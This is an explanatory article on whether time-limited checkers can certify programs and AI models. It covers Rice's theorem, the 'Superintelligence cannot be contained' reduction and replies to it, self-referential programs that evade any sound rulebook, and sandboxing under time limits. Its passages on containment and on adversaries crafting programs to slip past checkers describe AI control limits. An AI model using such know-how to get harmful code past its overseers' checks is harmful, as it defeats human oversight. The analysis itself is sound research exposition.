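# Can a time-limited checker certify programs and AI models it cannot fully simulate?

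## What does it mean to certify a program one cannot fully simulate?

Program verification is the part of computer science that studies how to establish what a program will do before anyone relies on it. A *checker* is a procedure, usually itself a program, that receives a program or an AI model together with a requirement and must determine whether the requirement holds. To *certify* is to answer yes with a guarantee that the answer is correct, either with certainty or except with a stated probability of error.

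The simplest way to check a program is to *simulate* it, which means running it step by step and observing what it does. For a payroll script that finishes in a second, that may be enough. Simulation isn't enough when the program runs for longer than the checker's time limit, never stops, or accepts more inputs than anyone could try. This problem has become more pressing now that language models write code and submit it for execution. In the single-author preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an AI assistant that submits small programs and a checker (he calls it a gatekeeper) that has to decide from the code alone whether each one may run.

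A *program* is a finite text in a fixed language that a machine carries out step by step. It may run forever, as does a five-line program that prints the square numbers one after another. A *semantic property* concerns what a program does, such as never deleting a file, rather than how its text is written, such as being under a hundred lines long. Pérez-Acle makes this precise with an observer who sees a program's visible actions and final answers but not its internal steps or how long it takes. If two programs look the same to this observer on every input, a semantic property must hold for both or for neither. Speed requirements are not semantic under this definition, so a deadline has to be added separately as part of the question.

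### A short program whose safety is an open problem

In 1742 Christian Goldbach sent Leonhard Euler a conjecture that is now stated as follows: every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 8 is 3 + 5. Nobody has proved the conjecture. Pérez-Acle turns it into a program that checks each even number in turn, starting from 4. If the program finds a number that is not the sum of two primes, it performs a forbidden action; otherwise it goes on to the next number. In his example the forbidden action is opening a safe, but it could also be wiping a database.

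This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. If some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, the program reaches it after finitely many steps and acts. Otherwise, it searches forever and never acts. The code is short and nothing in it is hidden, but a reader can understand every line and still not know whether the program is safe.

Running it for a long time does not help much either. There is no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a checker that had followed the program that far would not have observed the forbidden action. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* describes a case in number theory where such evidence misleads. A standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number never comes out below the true count for numbers up to 10¹⁹, but it has been proved to do so near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. A program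 that performed the forbidden action on finding such a case would be unsafe, even though it would look harmless in any test anyone could run.

Proving a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture does not certify the program either. According to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese technology report, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved one such version, in which the two summands need not be primes so long as each has an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 does. The proof reportedly passed a check in Lean, software that tests every step of a proof written as code. If so, it settles the safety of a different program, which looks for an even number with no such pair of summands.

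### What a verdict is worth

A checker is *sound* if it never certifies a program that lacks the property, and *complete* if it certifies every program that has it. Suppose the language has a single instruction for the forbidden action. A checker that certifies only programs whose text does not contain this instruction is sound and very fast. It is not complete, because it does not certify a harmless program in which the instruction sits behind the condition "if 1 = 2" and so never runs. It is easy to achieve either soundness or completeness alone. For example, a checker that certifies every program is complete.

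A checker *abstains* when it answers "don't know". The fast checker should abstain on the Goldbach program, which contains the instruction but may never execute it. Abstaining keeps a checker sound but makes it incomplete. Almost every practical certification method abstains on some programs, so it is useful to ask how often a method abstains and on which programs.

A property is *decidable* if one procedure, which always stops, gives the correct answer for every program. "Performs the forbidden action within its first thousand steps" is decidable, because a checker can run any program for a thousand steps and see whether it performs the action. Decidability concerns a single procedure for a whole class of programs, so an *unsolved* question about one program does not make a property *undecidable*. For the Goldbach program alone, either the procedure that prints "safe" or the one that prints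 "unsafe" is correct, but nobody knows which. Pérez-Acle's remark that no rulebook can certify the Goldbach program unless someone proves the conjecture therefore needs a slight qualification. A checker built to answer "safe" for this one program would be sound if the conjecture is true. But nobody can yet show that it is sound, so its guarantee is of little use to someone deciding whether to run the program.

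A property is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually accepts every program that has it and never accepts one that doesn't. The procedure may run forever on programs that lack the property. "Performs the forbidden action at some time" is confirmable, since the checker can run the program and wait. Pérez-Acle compares this to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it rings. The opposite property, "never performs it", is not confirmable for programs in general, which follows from Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will halt. If a property and its opposite are both confirmable, the property is decidable, because the checker can alternate between the two procedures until one accepts, which must eventually happen.

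A *certificate* is finite evidence that a program has some property, and a checker can test this evidence by a procedure that always stops. If a program is unsafe, the number of the step at which it acts is a certificate, which the checker can test by running the program for that many steps. A property has certificates exactly when it is confirmable. If it has certificates, a checker can confirm it by trying all candidates in order until one passes, though this search may never end. Conversely, if a procedure confirms the property, the time it takes to accept can serve as the certificate.

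The natural certificate for the safety of the Goldbach program would be a formal proof of the conjecture. Such a proof can be very large and still be useful. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* puts its code at 17 million lines and reports that two independent groups declared full confidence in it the next day. Alpöge said he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. So a checker can test a certificate that nobody fully understands. However, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that the proof checker Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and a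 person still has to confirm that this statement is the intended one. Likewise, a certificate that a program "never executes the delete instruction" does not rule out that the program overwrites the same files with zeros.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

"Will this program behave?" can stand for at least four different questions, and the phrase "cannot fully simulate" means something different in each.

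| What the checker judges | Example | Obstacle to simulating everything |
|---|---|---|
| One run, up to a deadline of T steps | Does the Goldbach program act within 10³⁰ steps? | Too many steps |
| One run, forever | Does the Goldbach program ever act? | No last step |
| All inputs of a fixed size, each run short | Does an image classifier ever label a stop sign as a speed limit? | Too many inputs |
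| All inputs, forever | Does a server eventually answer every request? | No end to the inputs, and no last step in a run |

With a deadline the question is decidable, but simulating the program until the deadline may take too long. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 30,000 years for 10³⁰ steps. A clever checker might get the answer sooner by reading the code, but in the worst case it would save little time. A deadline also changes what a yes means. A program that idles for T steps and performs the forbidden action at step T + 1 meets the requirement with a deadline of T steps but violates the requirement without one.

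Real computers are finite, so "forever" is a fiction, and recognizing this moves a question from the second row of the table to the first. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so a program confined to it that has run for 2ᵐ steps without acting has repeated a state and will keep repeating the same cycle without ever acting. But even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far too many steps to run. The argument also assumes that the program receives no new input during the run. And it changes the program. On a real laptop, the Goldbach search eventually meets an even number too large to store, and what happens then depends on how the programmer handled running out of memory, not on the conjecture.

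When the inputs have a fixed size, running the program on any one of them may be easy, but there can still be too many to try. For example, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of just 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, so a checker cannot test them all.

The server in the last row is harder to judge than the Goldbach program. Watching the Goldbach program would eventually reveal any violation, but watching the server can neither confirm a violation nor rule one out. An answer to one customer is no evidence that the next will get one, and a customer who is still waiting may just have a slow request.

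### Where AI models belong

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula whose constants, the *weights*, come from training. One *forward pass* evaluates the formula once on an input, layer by layer, and takes a fixed number of operations for an input of a given length. Anyone with the weights and the hardware can carry out this finite computation, so a given model's output on a given input is decidable. If the model picks its words partly at random, the checker can treat the random numbers as part of the input, and the output is still decidable.

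The network's behavior over all its inputs belongs in the third row. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. A company that tests the model on ten million of them has simulated each of those runs completely but has covered almost none of the possible prompts. Whether this matters depends on how the failures are distributed and whether someone is deliberately looking for them.

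An agent differs because it runs the model in a loop. The model produces an output, software carries it out as a search or a command, and the result goes back in as new input, while notes from earlier rounds stay in a memory that can grow. The weights don't fix the number of rounds, so the system behaves like a program with no fixed end and belongs in the second or fourth row. If the operator limits the rounds, a single run has a deadline again. Even then, the program text doesn't include the replies from websites and people. A checker has to either allow for every possible reply or assume something about which replies will come, and in the second case the certificate applies only if the assumption is true.

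It also matters whether the checker judges the model or what the model writes. Pérez-Acle's checker judges only the programs that the assistant submits, which can be of any kind, including the Goldbach program. A checker that judged the assistant itself would have to check a network with a fixed architecture for a property such as "gives no dangerous advice", which nobody has yet managed to write as a formula.

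### How the cost of checking grows

Decidability guarantees that the checker eventually stops, but not how soon. Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the computing resources needed to solve them grow with the length n of the input. *Polynomial* growth is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and theorists treat it as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

Five complexity classes are enough for most of what follows. The stock example for two of them is the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, which Lance Fortnow gives in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

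- **P**: a procedure can solve the problem in polynomial time. Checking whether 300 given people are all friends is in P, as it takes 44,850 look-ups.
- **NP**: every yes answer has a short certificate that a checker can test in polynomial time. "Is there a group of 300 mutual friends?" is in NP, with the list of names as certificate, although nobody knows a way of finding the list that is much faster than trying all the groups.
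- **coNP**: every no answer has such a certificate. "Is there no such group?" is in coNP. So is "is this program safe on all n-bit inputs?" when each run is short, because a single bad input refutes it.
- **PSPACE**: a procedure can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Whether a program confined to m bits ever acts is in PSPACE, since the checker can run it for 2ᵐ steps using little more memory than the program itself.
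- **EXP**: a procedure can solve the problem in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. Whether a program acts before a deadline T is in EXP, because a deadline of 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 digits to write down.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, these lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside EXP. P and EXP differ by the time hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns (1965), which shows that a machine with sufficiently more time can solve problems that no machine can solve with less. At least one step from P to NP to PSPACE to EXP must therefore add new problems, but nobody has proved which. Theorists only conjecture that P differs from NP and from PSPACE, and that NP differs from coNP. Pérez-Acle notes that it is open even whether all of EXP lies inside NP.

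The distinction between proved and conjectured results matters at the moment. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that many results in the field assume, and raised it by a point when the same two companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. He thinks a proof of P ≠ NP could follow soon. Fortnow, who is just as convinced that P ≠ NP, does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. This uncertainty affects any theorem that no fast checker exists *unless P = NP*, but not one that rests on the proved gap between P and EXP.

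Neither kind of theorem settles what happens on the programs people write. The classes describe the worst case as n grows, and Computational Complexity points out that this can be a poor guide to practice. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and existing solvers could continue to work well on the instances that matter even if P differs from NP.

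## Why can no procedure certify every safe program?

The impossibility results about certifying programs go back to the *halting problem*, the task of determining whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure does this correctly for every program and input.

To see why, suppose such a procedure, D, exists. It takes the text of a program and an input, always stops, and returns either "stops" or "runs forever". Now consider a program G that takes the text of a program as input. G uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own text. G then loops forever if D returns "stops", and stops if D returns "runs forever".

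Now suppose G runs on its own text. If D predicts that G stops, G runs forever, and if D predicts that G runs forever, G stops. D is wrong either way, so no procedure can always be right. Mathematicians call this argument *diagonal* because, in a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, G reverses the predictions on the diagonal, where each program runs on its own text.

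Anyone who sees D answer "runs forever" knows that G will stop. Somebody could write a better procedure that gets G right, but it would fail on another program built from that procedure in the same way. So the argument shows that each procedure fails on some program, but it doesn't show that any single program defeats every procedure.

Halting is confirmable. If running forever were confirmable too, halting would be decidable, which it is not, so running forever is not confirmable. Most of the results below follow from this. Their proofs build a program whose behavior depends on whether another program M ever stops, so a verdict on the first program also settles whether M stops.

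### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. *Non-trivial* means that at least one program has the property and at least one lacks it.

For the proof, let z be a program that runs forever without doing anything visible, and suppose that z lacks the property. (If z has it, the same argument works for the opposite property, which is decidable exactly when the original is.) Some program q has the property, because the property is non-trivial. Given any program M, we can build a program r that first runs M invisibly and then, if M stops, behaves exactly like q. If M stops, the observer sees what q does, so r has the property. If M never stops, the observer sees nothing, as with z, so r lacks it. A procedure that decided the property would therefore decide whether M stops. Computer scientists call this translation of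 one question into another a *reduction*.

The theorem depends on all of its conditions. The property "is under a hundred lines long" is not semantic, and a checker can decide it by counting lines. In a language that cannot delete files, "never deletes a file" is trivial, so a checker can certify every program without reading it. The procedure must also handle all programs, including every r in the proof. If a language excludes these programs, for example because it has no unbounded loops, the proof doesn't apply to it.

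### "Run this program, then do harm"

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied the reduction to AI. They asked whether any procedure can determine if a machine running a given program on data about the state of the world will harm humans. To prove that none can, they constructed a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) and then calls a routine that harms humans. The Turing machine only calculates, so it can't hurt anyone itself. The whole program is therefore harmful if and only if the Turing machine stops.

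This proof is correct, but applying it to superintelligence requires a further assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate every Turing machine and that its language contains a harmful operation, and they conclude that nobody can compute whether to contain it. But a machine that can run any program may not be able to do harm afterward. Consider an interpreter that runs whatever program it receives inside a sealed environment and prints the result on a screen. It can simulate every Turing machine, and its own language may include an instruction for sending email. If the interpreter's code never uses that instruction, it is easy to certify that it sends no email. The reduction works on one fixed machine only if, for any chosen program, some input makes the machine run that program and do harm when the program stops.

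The definition of containment also matters, because it requires a control strategy to block R when R would do harm and allow it otherwise. Blocking every program would prevent all harm, but it doesn't count as containment because it also blocks harmless programs. The result rules out a checker that is both sound and complete, but it does not rule out a sound checker that rejects some harmless programs. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is therefore stronger than the theorem supports.

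*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) adds in its journal version that approximate methods may help, but that at best an arbitrarily small but positive error rate would remain. This rate can only be a share of programs, which depends on the programs the checker is likely to be given, and not a small probability of error on each program. Pérez-Acle shows that if a checker flips coins and is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program, then another checker can do without the coins and never err. The second checker goes through all sequences of s coin flips, for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and counts how often the first checker has given each answer within s steps. The right answer eventually accounts for more than half of the sequences, while the wrong one never accounts for more than a third. Since a checker that never errs is impossible, a coin-flipping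 checker that is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program is impossible too.

### What finite evidence can confirm

Undecidability alone doesn't tell us which answers, yes or no, a procedure can't always confirm. Pérez-Acle considers the two kinds of answer separately for three requirements. The first is that the program never does some forbidden thing X. The second is secrecy, which means that a program given a secret bit must publish the same report, possibly an endless one, whether the bit is 0 or 1. The observer again has no clock, so can't tell a finished report from a slow one. The third is responsiveness, which means that every request eventually gets an answer.

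His proofs use five programs, each built from an arbitrary program M.

| Program built from M | If M never stops | If M stops |
|---|---|---|
| Run M, then do X | Never does X: complies | Does X: violates |
| Run M, then publish the secret | Publishes nothing: complies | Leaks the secret: violates |
| If the secret is 0, publish 0; if it is 1, run M and then publish 0 | The two reports differ: violates | The two reports agree: complies |
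| On request number n, run M for n steps and answer only if M has not stopped | Answers every request: complies | Ignores all requests from some number on: violates |
| On any request, run M, then answer | Never answers: violates | Answers every request: complies |

A procedure that confirmed every verdict in the middle column would also confirm, for every M that never stops, that M never stops. No procedure can do this. So no procedure can confirm every case of compliance with any of the three requirements, or every violation of secrecy or responsiveness. The only remaining verdicts are violations of "never do X", which a checker can confirm by running the program.

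The negative result for violations of secrecy holds only if the observer has no clock. If timing counts as part of the report, a leak produces a difference at a definite moment, and a checker can find it by running two copies of the program side by side. Secrecy then behaves like "never do X". But counting timing also means that a program violates secrecy if it publishes the same report more slowly for one value of the secret, even if nobody is timing it.

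Responsiveness is harder to decide than "never do X". If a checker could consult an oracle that correctly answers any halting question ("does this program stop?"), it could decide whether a program ever does X. It would ask the oracle about a second program that watches the first and stops if the first does X. Pérez-Acle proves that even with the oracle, the checker couldn't decide responsiveness, or secrecy as he defines it. Deciding responsiveness involves a separate halting question for each of infinitely many requests.

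The *Rice-Shapiro theorem* gives the general rule behind this pattern for the functions that programs compute, and Pérez-Acle proves a version for visible actions. A *finite record* describes finitely many events on finitely many inputs, such as "on input 0 the program published 5 and then did X". A semantic property is confirmable if and only if some procedure can list finite records such that a program has the property exactly when its behavior contains one of them.

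A program can't lose a confirmable property by doing more. "Never does X" is not confirmable, because a program that does nothing has the property but would lose it by doing X a year later. The proof is by reduction. Suppose that p has a property and that q, which does everything p does and then something more, lacks it. Given any program M, build a program that behaves like p while it runs M out of sight, and that carries out the rest of q's actions if M stops. This program has the property if and only if M never stops. No procedure can confirm that for every M that never stops, so none can confirm the property for every program that has it.

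A confirmable property must also depend on only a finite part of a program's behavior. Responsiveness does not meet this condition, since a finite record covers only finitely many requests. To prove the general claim, suppose a program p has the property, but no finite part of its behavior is enough for it. Then build a new program that runs M for a limited number of steps on each input, with more steps on later inputs. If M has stopped by then, the new program gives no output. Otherwise it imitates p. If M ever stops, the new program shows only a finite part of p's behavior, so it lacks the property.

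Pérez-Acle concludes that people who write requirements should ask for something the program visibly does, such as calling an audit routine on input 0 or performing some event before any write. This works for a single input, because once a log entry has appeared before the first write, nothing the program does later can undo it. The advice is less useful for servers than it sounds, because a server would have to do this for every request, and that requirement is no easier to confirm than responsiveness.

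### A safe program that a given checker misses

A *rulebook*, in Pérez-Acle's sense, is a finite set of rules together with a procedure that tests certificates. A broad rulebook might certify every program that comes with a formal proof of safety from the standard axioms of mathematics. The programs that a rulebook certifies always form a confirmable class, and the safe programs don't, so every sound rulebook misses some safe program. For formal proofs, this is a version of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem: some program never does X, but the axioms don't prove it. A sound rulebook must miss infinitely many safe programs, because if it missed only finitely many, adding a list of them would make it complete.

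Pérez-Acle also shows how to write one of the missed programs. The program, q, contains the rulebook's certificate test. It goes through all possible certificates in order, tests whether each one certifies q itself, and does X as soon as one passes. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, shows that a program can always be written to refer to its own text in this way.

The program q searches for a certificate of its own safety and does X, the unsafe action, if it finds one. If the rulebook certified q, q would find the certificate and do X, so a sound rulebook never certifies q. The search therefore never ends and q never does X, which makes q safe. If the certificate test is n bits long, q is n bits long plus a constant for the search. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple sound checkers whose code was 64 to 409 characters long, which took an additional 938 to 949 characters.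 None of the checkers certified its q, and none of these programs did X in 100,000 steps.

The last paragraph proved that q is safe if the rulebook is sound, so anyone who accepts that the rulebook is sound can add q to it. The new rulebook is still sound, but it is slightly longer and misses another program, built from it in the same way. So there is no safe program that all sound rulebooks miss. If the rulebook works with formal proofs, its axioms can't prove the rulebook sound, since such a proof would lead to a proof that q is safe.

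Similar programs exist for secrecy and responsiveness, but Pérez-Acle's example of missed compliance with responsiveness doesn't work as printed. The program searches for a certificate of its own compliance, loops forever if it finds one, and otherwise answers the request. But when there is no certificate, the search never ends, so the program never answers. Testing only the first n certificates on request number n fixes this. If one of them passed, the program would ignore all later requests, and the rulebook would be unsound. With a sound rulebook, then, none passes, and the program answers every request.

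### Does complexity put a program out of reach?

The result about rulebooks resembles a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974 about *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, but most strings don't. Fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs are shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand 1,000-bit strings have a complexity below 990. Yet Chaitin proved that for any sound formal theory, there is a limit such that the theory can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it.

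To see this, suppose a theory proves, for some large number n, that a particular string has complexity greater than n. We can then write a program that searches the theory's proofs until it finds one showing that some string x has complexity greater than n, and prints x. This program consists of a fixed part, which describes the theory and the search, and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits. It prints x, so the complexity of x is less than n, and the theory has proved something false. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, for instance, the theory can't prove that any particular string has complexity much above 10,000.

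In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) uses this argument to claim a limit on checking AI systems. He considers single cases rather than whole programs, where a case consists of an input, the system's output and a policy, such as a camera image, a car's decision to brake and a rule about stopping distance. His theorem is that, for large n, no sound theory can prove that any particular case both complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n. He infers that no fixed checker can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity, and the abstract can be read as saying that such a checker can certify none of them.

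Neither conclusion follows. The theorem concerns proofs of both compliance and a claim about complexity. By Chaitin's theorem, the complexity claim is unprovable on its own, so the theorem about both claims would hold even for a policy that every case satisfies. It doesn't prevent a theory from proving compliance alone.

There are also simple counterexamples. If the policy is that a car must drive no faster than 100 km/h, a checker can compare the chosen speed with 100 and certify every compliant case, however complex the camera image. Similarly, the sound checker that accepts any program without the forbidden instruction certifies programs of unlimited complexity, because a harmless program can contain an arbitrarily long random string as data.

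A weaker claim is true for some policies. If the output is a program and the policy is that this program never deletes a file, the compliant cases are not confirmable, so every sound checker misses infinitely many of them. Only finitely many cases fall below any given level of complexity, so some of the missed ones exceed it. This follows from the halting problem, not from Hasan's theorem, and a checker can still certify many complex cases.

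Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This can be good advice, but it wouldn't help if his conclusion were right. By his definition, a checker certifies a case when the theory contains a proof that the case complies. If no such proof exists, the AI system can't attach one.

### One program instead of all programs

The main objection to applying these theorems to AI is that nobody needs to check all programs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research center at the University of Cambridge, raised it in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply to the 2021 article. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and engineers regularly reason about far more complicated ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical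 statement. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs as subroutines.

Particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved, as busy beavers show. A *busy beaver* is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and writes as many symbols as any machine with the same number of states can write before stopping. No procedure can recognize busy beavers of every size. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues pointed out that nobody had proved whether about 40 five-state machines run forever, and they took this as a sign of how hard a superintelligence would be to check. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, but the general problem is still undecidable.

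Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricting the class of programs would not solve the problem, because a superintelligent machine would be written in a language that can express every computation and would take the state of the world as its input. The first reason is weak, since the program that prints "I am not dangerous" can be written in such a language too. The second is stronger, because nobody can yet describe formally which states of the world count as harm. But that is a problem with stating the safety requirement, and it would remain even if halting were decidable.

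The objection has limits. A program can be short and fully specified and still have no known proof of safety, as the Goldbach program shows. CSER writes that it takes deliberate effort to make a program unpredictable in principle. This seems right for ordinary programs, since when Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language, sound methods certified 98.2% of them as safe. However, someone who wants to get a harmful program past a checker will make that effort. The objection also works best when people design a system to be checkable. Developers train neural networks to perform well, and training doesn't produce an argument that the resulting weights are safe. CSER itself warns that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

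Still, an adversary can't use these theorems to get a harmful program certified by a sound checker. The theorems do make the checker less useful, because it has to refuse some safe programs, like q. Their authors must then rewrite them or supply better evidence.

### Machines that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems so that their alignment is decidable. It assumes a *judge function* that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. An ordinary neural network always stops, so if its inputs are L bits long, a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ of them and apply the judge function to each result.

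Because this is far too slow for most networks, Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter that applies the judge function to each output before release and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. No one then has to check the network itself, because every released output either has passed the judge function or is the default. The remaining difficulty, which they acknowledge, is writing a judge function that captures what people want.

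Agents complicate this, because their loop may never end. The earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), proposes a step counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of rounds. It also concedes that a judge function for single outputs doesn't guarantee what the agent does over many rounds. For example, a hundred emails may each be acceptable but together give away a secret. Melo and colleagues also stress that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned.

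Knowing that a program always stops is not enough to make its behavior decidable, despite what the title of Melo and colleagues' paper suggests. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that, on input n, runs a machine M for n steps and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops, but it outputs 0 on every input if and only if M never stops, which no procedure can decide for every M. The example needs infinitely many inputs, so the proposal by Melo and colleagues depends on its fixed input length.

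Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that undecidability applies to finite machines too. He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about *finite structures*, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as 50 computers and their connections. Given one structure and a sentence like "every computer is connected to some other", a checker can test the sentence by going through the objects. Some sentences of this kind hold in *all* finite structures, but Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no procedure can confirm this for every one of them.

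The proof is also a reduction from halting. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M. The objects stand for moments and tape positions, and the relations record M's state and the symbols on the tape at each moment. The sentence requires that the run begin correctly, that each moment follow from the previous one by M's rules, and that M eventually stop. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence if and only if M stops. The sentence's negation therefore holds in all finite structures if and only if M never stops, and no procedure can confirm this for every M that never stops.

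This doesn't refute the proposal, because Melo and colleagues want to check a particular device, not every finite structure. A manufacturer with a thousand different devices could check them one after another. Gumbau Mezquita grants that safety is decidable for any one fixed structure, but he answers that a guarantee has to cover whatever configuration the system turns itself into next. If the system can't leave a device with m bits of memory, however, every version of it is among the device's 2ᵐ states, and an exhaustive search covers them all. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant only if the system can acquire memory without limit.

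Even then, the theorem only rules out a procedure that works for every sentence. A particular requirement may well have a proof that covers all sizes, just as induction can prove that a sorting program works on lists of every length. So the same objection applies to Gumbau Mezquita's reply as to the original theorems about arbitrary programs.

His remaining argument is about running time. Checking even one finite structure can be PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. He claims that if P differs from PSPACE, checking some requirements takes at least exponential time. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential.

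## Does a time limit on the program make checking fast?

Services that run other people's programs usually set a time limit. For example, Ethereum, a network that runs small programs for a fee, gives each transaction a budget of "gas". Each step uses some of it, and the program stops when the gas runs out. Under such a limit, a checker only has to find out whether a program does the forbidden thing X within its first T steps, rather than whether it ever does X.

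A checker can always answer this question by running the program for T steps. It can check secrecy by running the program once for each value of the secret bit and comparing what the two runs have published by step T. It can check responsiveness by sending the program N requests and seeing whether each gets an answer within T steps. So all three requirements are decidable once they have a deadline.

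A time limit also changes which programs meet a requirement, and a longer limit doesn't always undo the change. When Pérez-Acle tested random programs for secrecy, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant ones, depending on program length. Extending the test from 64 steps to 4,096 did not lower these shares. All 5,434 programs that the longest test wrongly rejected publish the same endless sequence in the two runs being compared, but at different speeds, so one run has published more than the other whenever the test stops.

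Checking a program by running it for T steps takes T steps, so checking a month-long run takes a month. A faster checker would have to predict the result from the code.

### A program that asks the checker and does the opposite

Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can do much better than this on every program. The proof adapts the argument for the halting problem. Let D be a checker that receives a program's text and a deadline T and always gives the correct verdict. A program d can contain D, the number T and a way of reproducing its own text. When d starts, it runs D on its own text and T without any visible action. It then does X if D's verdict is "safe", and stops without doing anything if the verdict is "unsafe".

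Suppose the deadline is a million steps and D needs only 1,000 steps to judge d. D runs slower inside another program, say ten times slower, so d has the verdict after 10,000 steps. If the verdict is "safe", d does X long before the deadline, and if it is "unsafe", d never does X. D is wrong either way, so a D that is always right can't reach a verdict on d in 1,000 steps.

There is no contradiction if D is slow. If D takes 200,000 steps, d needs two million steps to get the verdict, so the deadline passes first. "Safe" is then the correct verdict, even though d does X after the deadline. In this example, D must take at least about 100,000 steps on d, a tenth of the deadline.

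The general statement is an inequality:

c · g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀

Here t is the time D takes to judge d, and ℓ is the length of D's input, which grows only with the number of digits in T. The function g and the constant c describe how much D slows down when it runs inside another program, and c₀ is the number of steps d needs to act on the verdict. On a machine that can reach any memory cell in one step, roughly as ordinary computers can, g is linear, so D's time on d must grow in proportion to T.

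Pérez-Acle's plain-language summary of the result is that if programs have an hour to run, any checker that answers sooner is wrong about some program. This slightly overstates the theorem, which allows for a constant factor. With a tenfold slowdown, it doesn't rule out a checker that takes six minutes. The bound is also in steps, not seconds, so a checker on a computer a hundred times faster can finish in a hundredth of the time. The theorem does rule out a checker whose time grows only with the number of digits in the deadline.

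In the worst case, therefore, checking a program in advance is no faster than running it in a *sandbox*, an environment that monitors the program as it runs and blocks X if the program attempts it. Both take about T steps, and the sandbox also produces the program's output. Checking in advance can still be worth the time if stopping the program halfway would do damage, for instance if the sandbox stops it after it has moved half of a company's files.

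Since d contains the checker D, it is longer than D. If D is a few hundred characters long, d can still be short enough to submit. But if D is a neural network with a terabyte of weights and the service accepts programs of up to 100 kilobytes, nobody can submit d. The theorem then shows neither that D ever errs on the programs it receives nor that D is reliable.

### A limit that needs no unproved assumption

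The argument about d is a version of the proof of Hartmanis and Stearns's time hierarchy theorem. The modern form of the theorem concerns Turing machines with several tapes and two time limits, f(n) and h(n), for inputs of length n. If h grows faster than f · log f, some problem can be solved within time h but not within time f. For example, some problems can be solved in n² steps but not in n^1.9. The proof uses a machine that receives the text of another machine, runs it on that text until the time is up, and gives the opposite answer. The factor log f accounts for the overhead of running one machine inside another.

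*Bounded halting* is the problem of deciding whether a program stops or does X within T steps. When T is written in ordinary digits, the problem is *EXP-complete*, meaning it is in EXP and every problem in EXP reduces to it in polynomial time.

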